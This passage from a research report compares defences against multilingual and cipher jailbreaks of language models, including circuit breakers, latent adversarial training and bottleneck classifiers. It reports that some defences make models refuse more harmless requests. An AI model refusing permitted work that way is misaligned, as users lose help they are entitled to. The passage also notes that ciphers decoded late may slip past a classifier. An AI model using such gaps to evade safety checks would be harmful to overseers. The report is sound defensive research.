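On harmful requests in other languages, circuit breakers reduced the attack success rate from 19.3% to 3.5% in Llama-3-8B and from 34.1% to 7.3% in Mistral-7B. A version of Mistral trained directly against attacks had a slightly lower rate, 4.7%. However, its conversation score fell from 7.60 to 6.00 out of 10, while the version with circuit breakers scored 7.53. Circuit breakers also raised refusals in ordinary user conversations from about 2% to 3.4% in one model and 6.2% in the other. The experiments did not separately test ciphers or rewritten scripts.

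Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, argue that the original tests of circuit breakers may have overestimated their resistance to attacks that directly alter the numbers representing the input. They caution that this finding may not apply to attacks made of ordinary text.

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for disturbed states instead. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and then trains it to behave well on them. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, the latent version searches among internal states. In simplified form, it solves

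$$\min_\Theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\Theta;\, h_\ell + \delta,\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the desired response and $\delta$ is the worst disturbance of size at most $\varepsilon$ to the state at layer $\ell$.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed latent adversarial training in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes* to protect against failures that developers have not anticipated. A later version, described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), uses disturbances chosen to elicit a particular kind of unwanted output.

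The method suits transformed input if the state for a Yoruba request is roughly the English state plus a disturbance. A model that refuses despite every disturbance up to size $\varepsilon$ would then also refuse in Yoruba, if the two states differ by no more than $\varepsilon$. For a cipher that the model has not decoded by layer $\ell$, the difference would probably be far larger, because the state would contain little of the request's meaning. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Dunca and colleagues that applies the targeted version to multilingual jailbreaks.

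### Which remedy fits which failure?

Each remedy works only if the failure has a particular cause. The table lists the cause each remedy assumes and its measured drawbacks. The drawbacks were measured with different tests on different models, so they can be compared only roughly.

| Remedy | What it assumes | If the model decodes the request late | Refusal of harmless requests | General ability |
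|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASA | The meaning is present at the bottleneck, but safety training is tied to language | Fails if the meaning arrives after the bottleneck | Not reported | Level or slightly higher |
| Calibrated classifier | The harm signal is present but too weak | Fails if the signal arrives after the classifier's layer | From 9.9% to 12.7% in low-resource languages | Level |
| Training in 44 languages | The safety data was too narrow | Could help if training builds later detectors or speeds up decoding | From 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench in Llama | MMLU down 8 points in Llama |
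| Circuit breakers | Harmful answers have recognisable internal states | Should still work if the answer is in plain language | From about 2% to 3.4% or 6.2% | Almost level |

A fix that works is only modest evidence for the explanation behind it. Circuit breakers would stop a harmful answer under any of the explanations, so their results in other languages provide almost no evidence about why the model failed to refuse. LASA is more informative, because its classifier could work in Swahili only if the bottleneck layer contained some sign of the harm. For the languages in its tests, this is evidence against a strict version of late decoding, in which the meaning emerges only near the output.

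The choice of method matters more for ciphers. Circuit breakers are the most promising of these methods if a model decodes ciphers after the bottleneck, and a classifier at the bottleneck could still catch requests that the model decodes earlier. A system using both would probably refuse any harmless request that either one wrongly refuses, so a fair test would need harmless requests in every cipher and language, including some that sound alarming.
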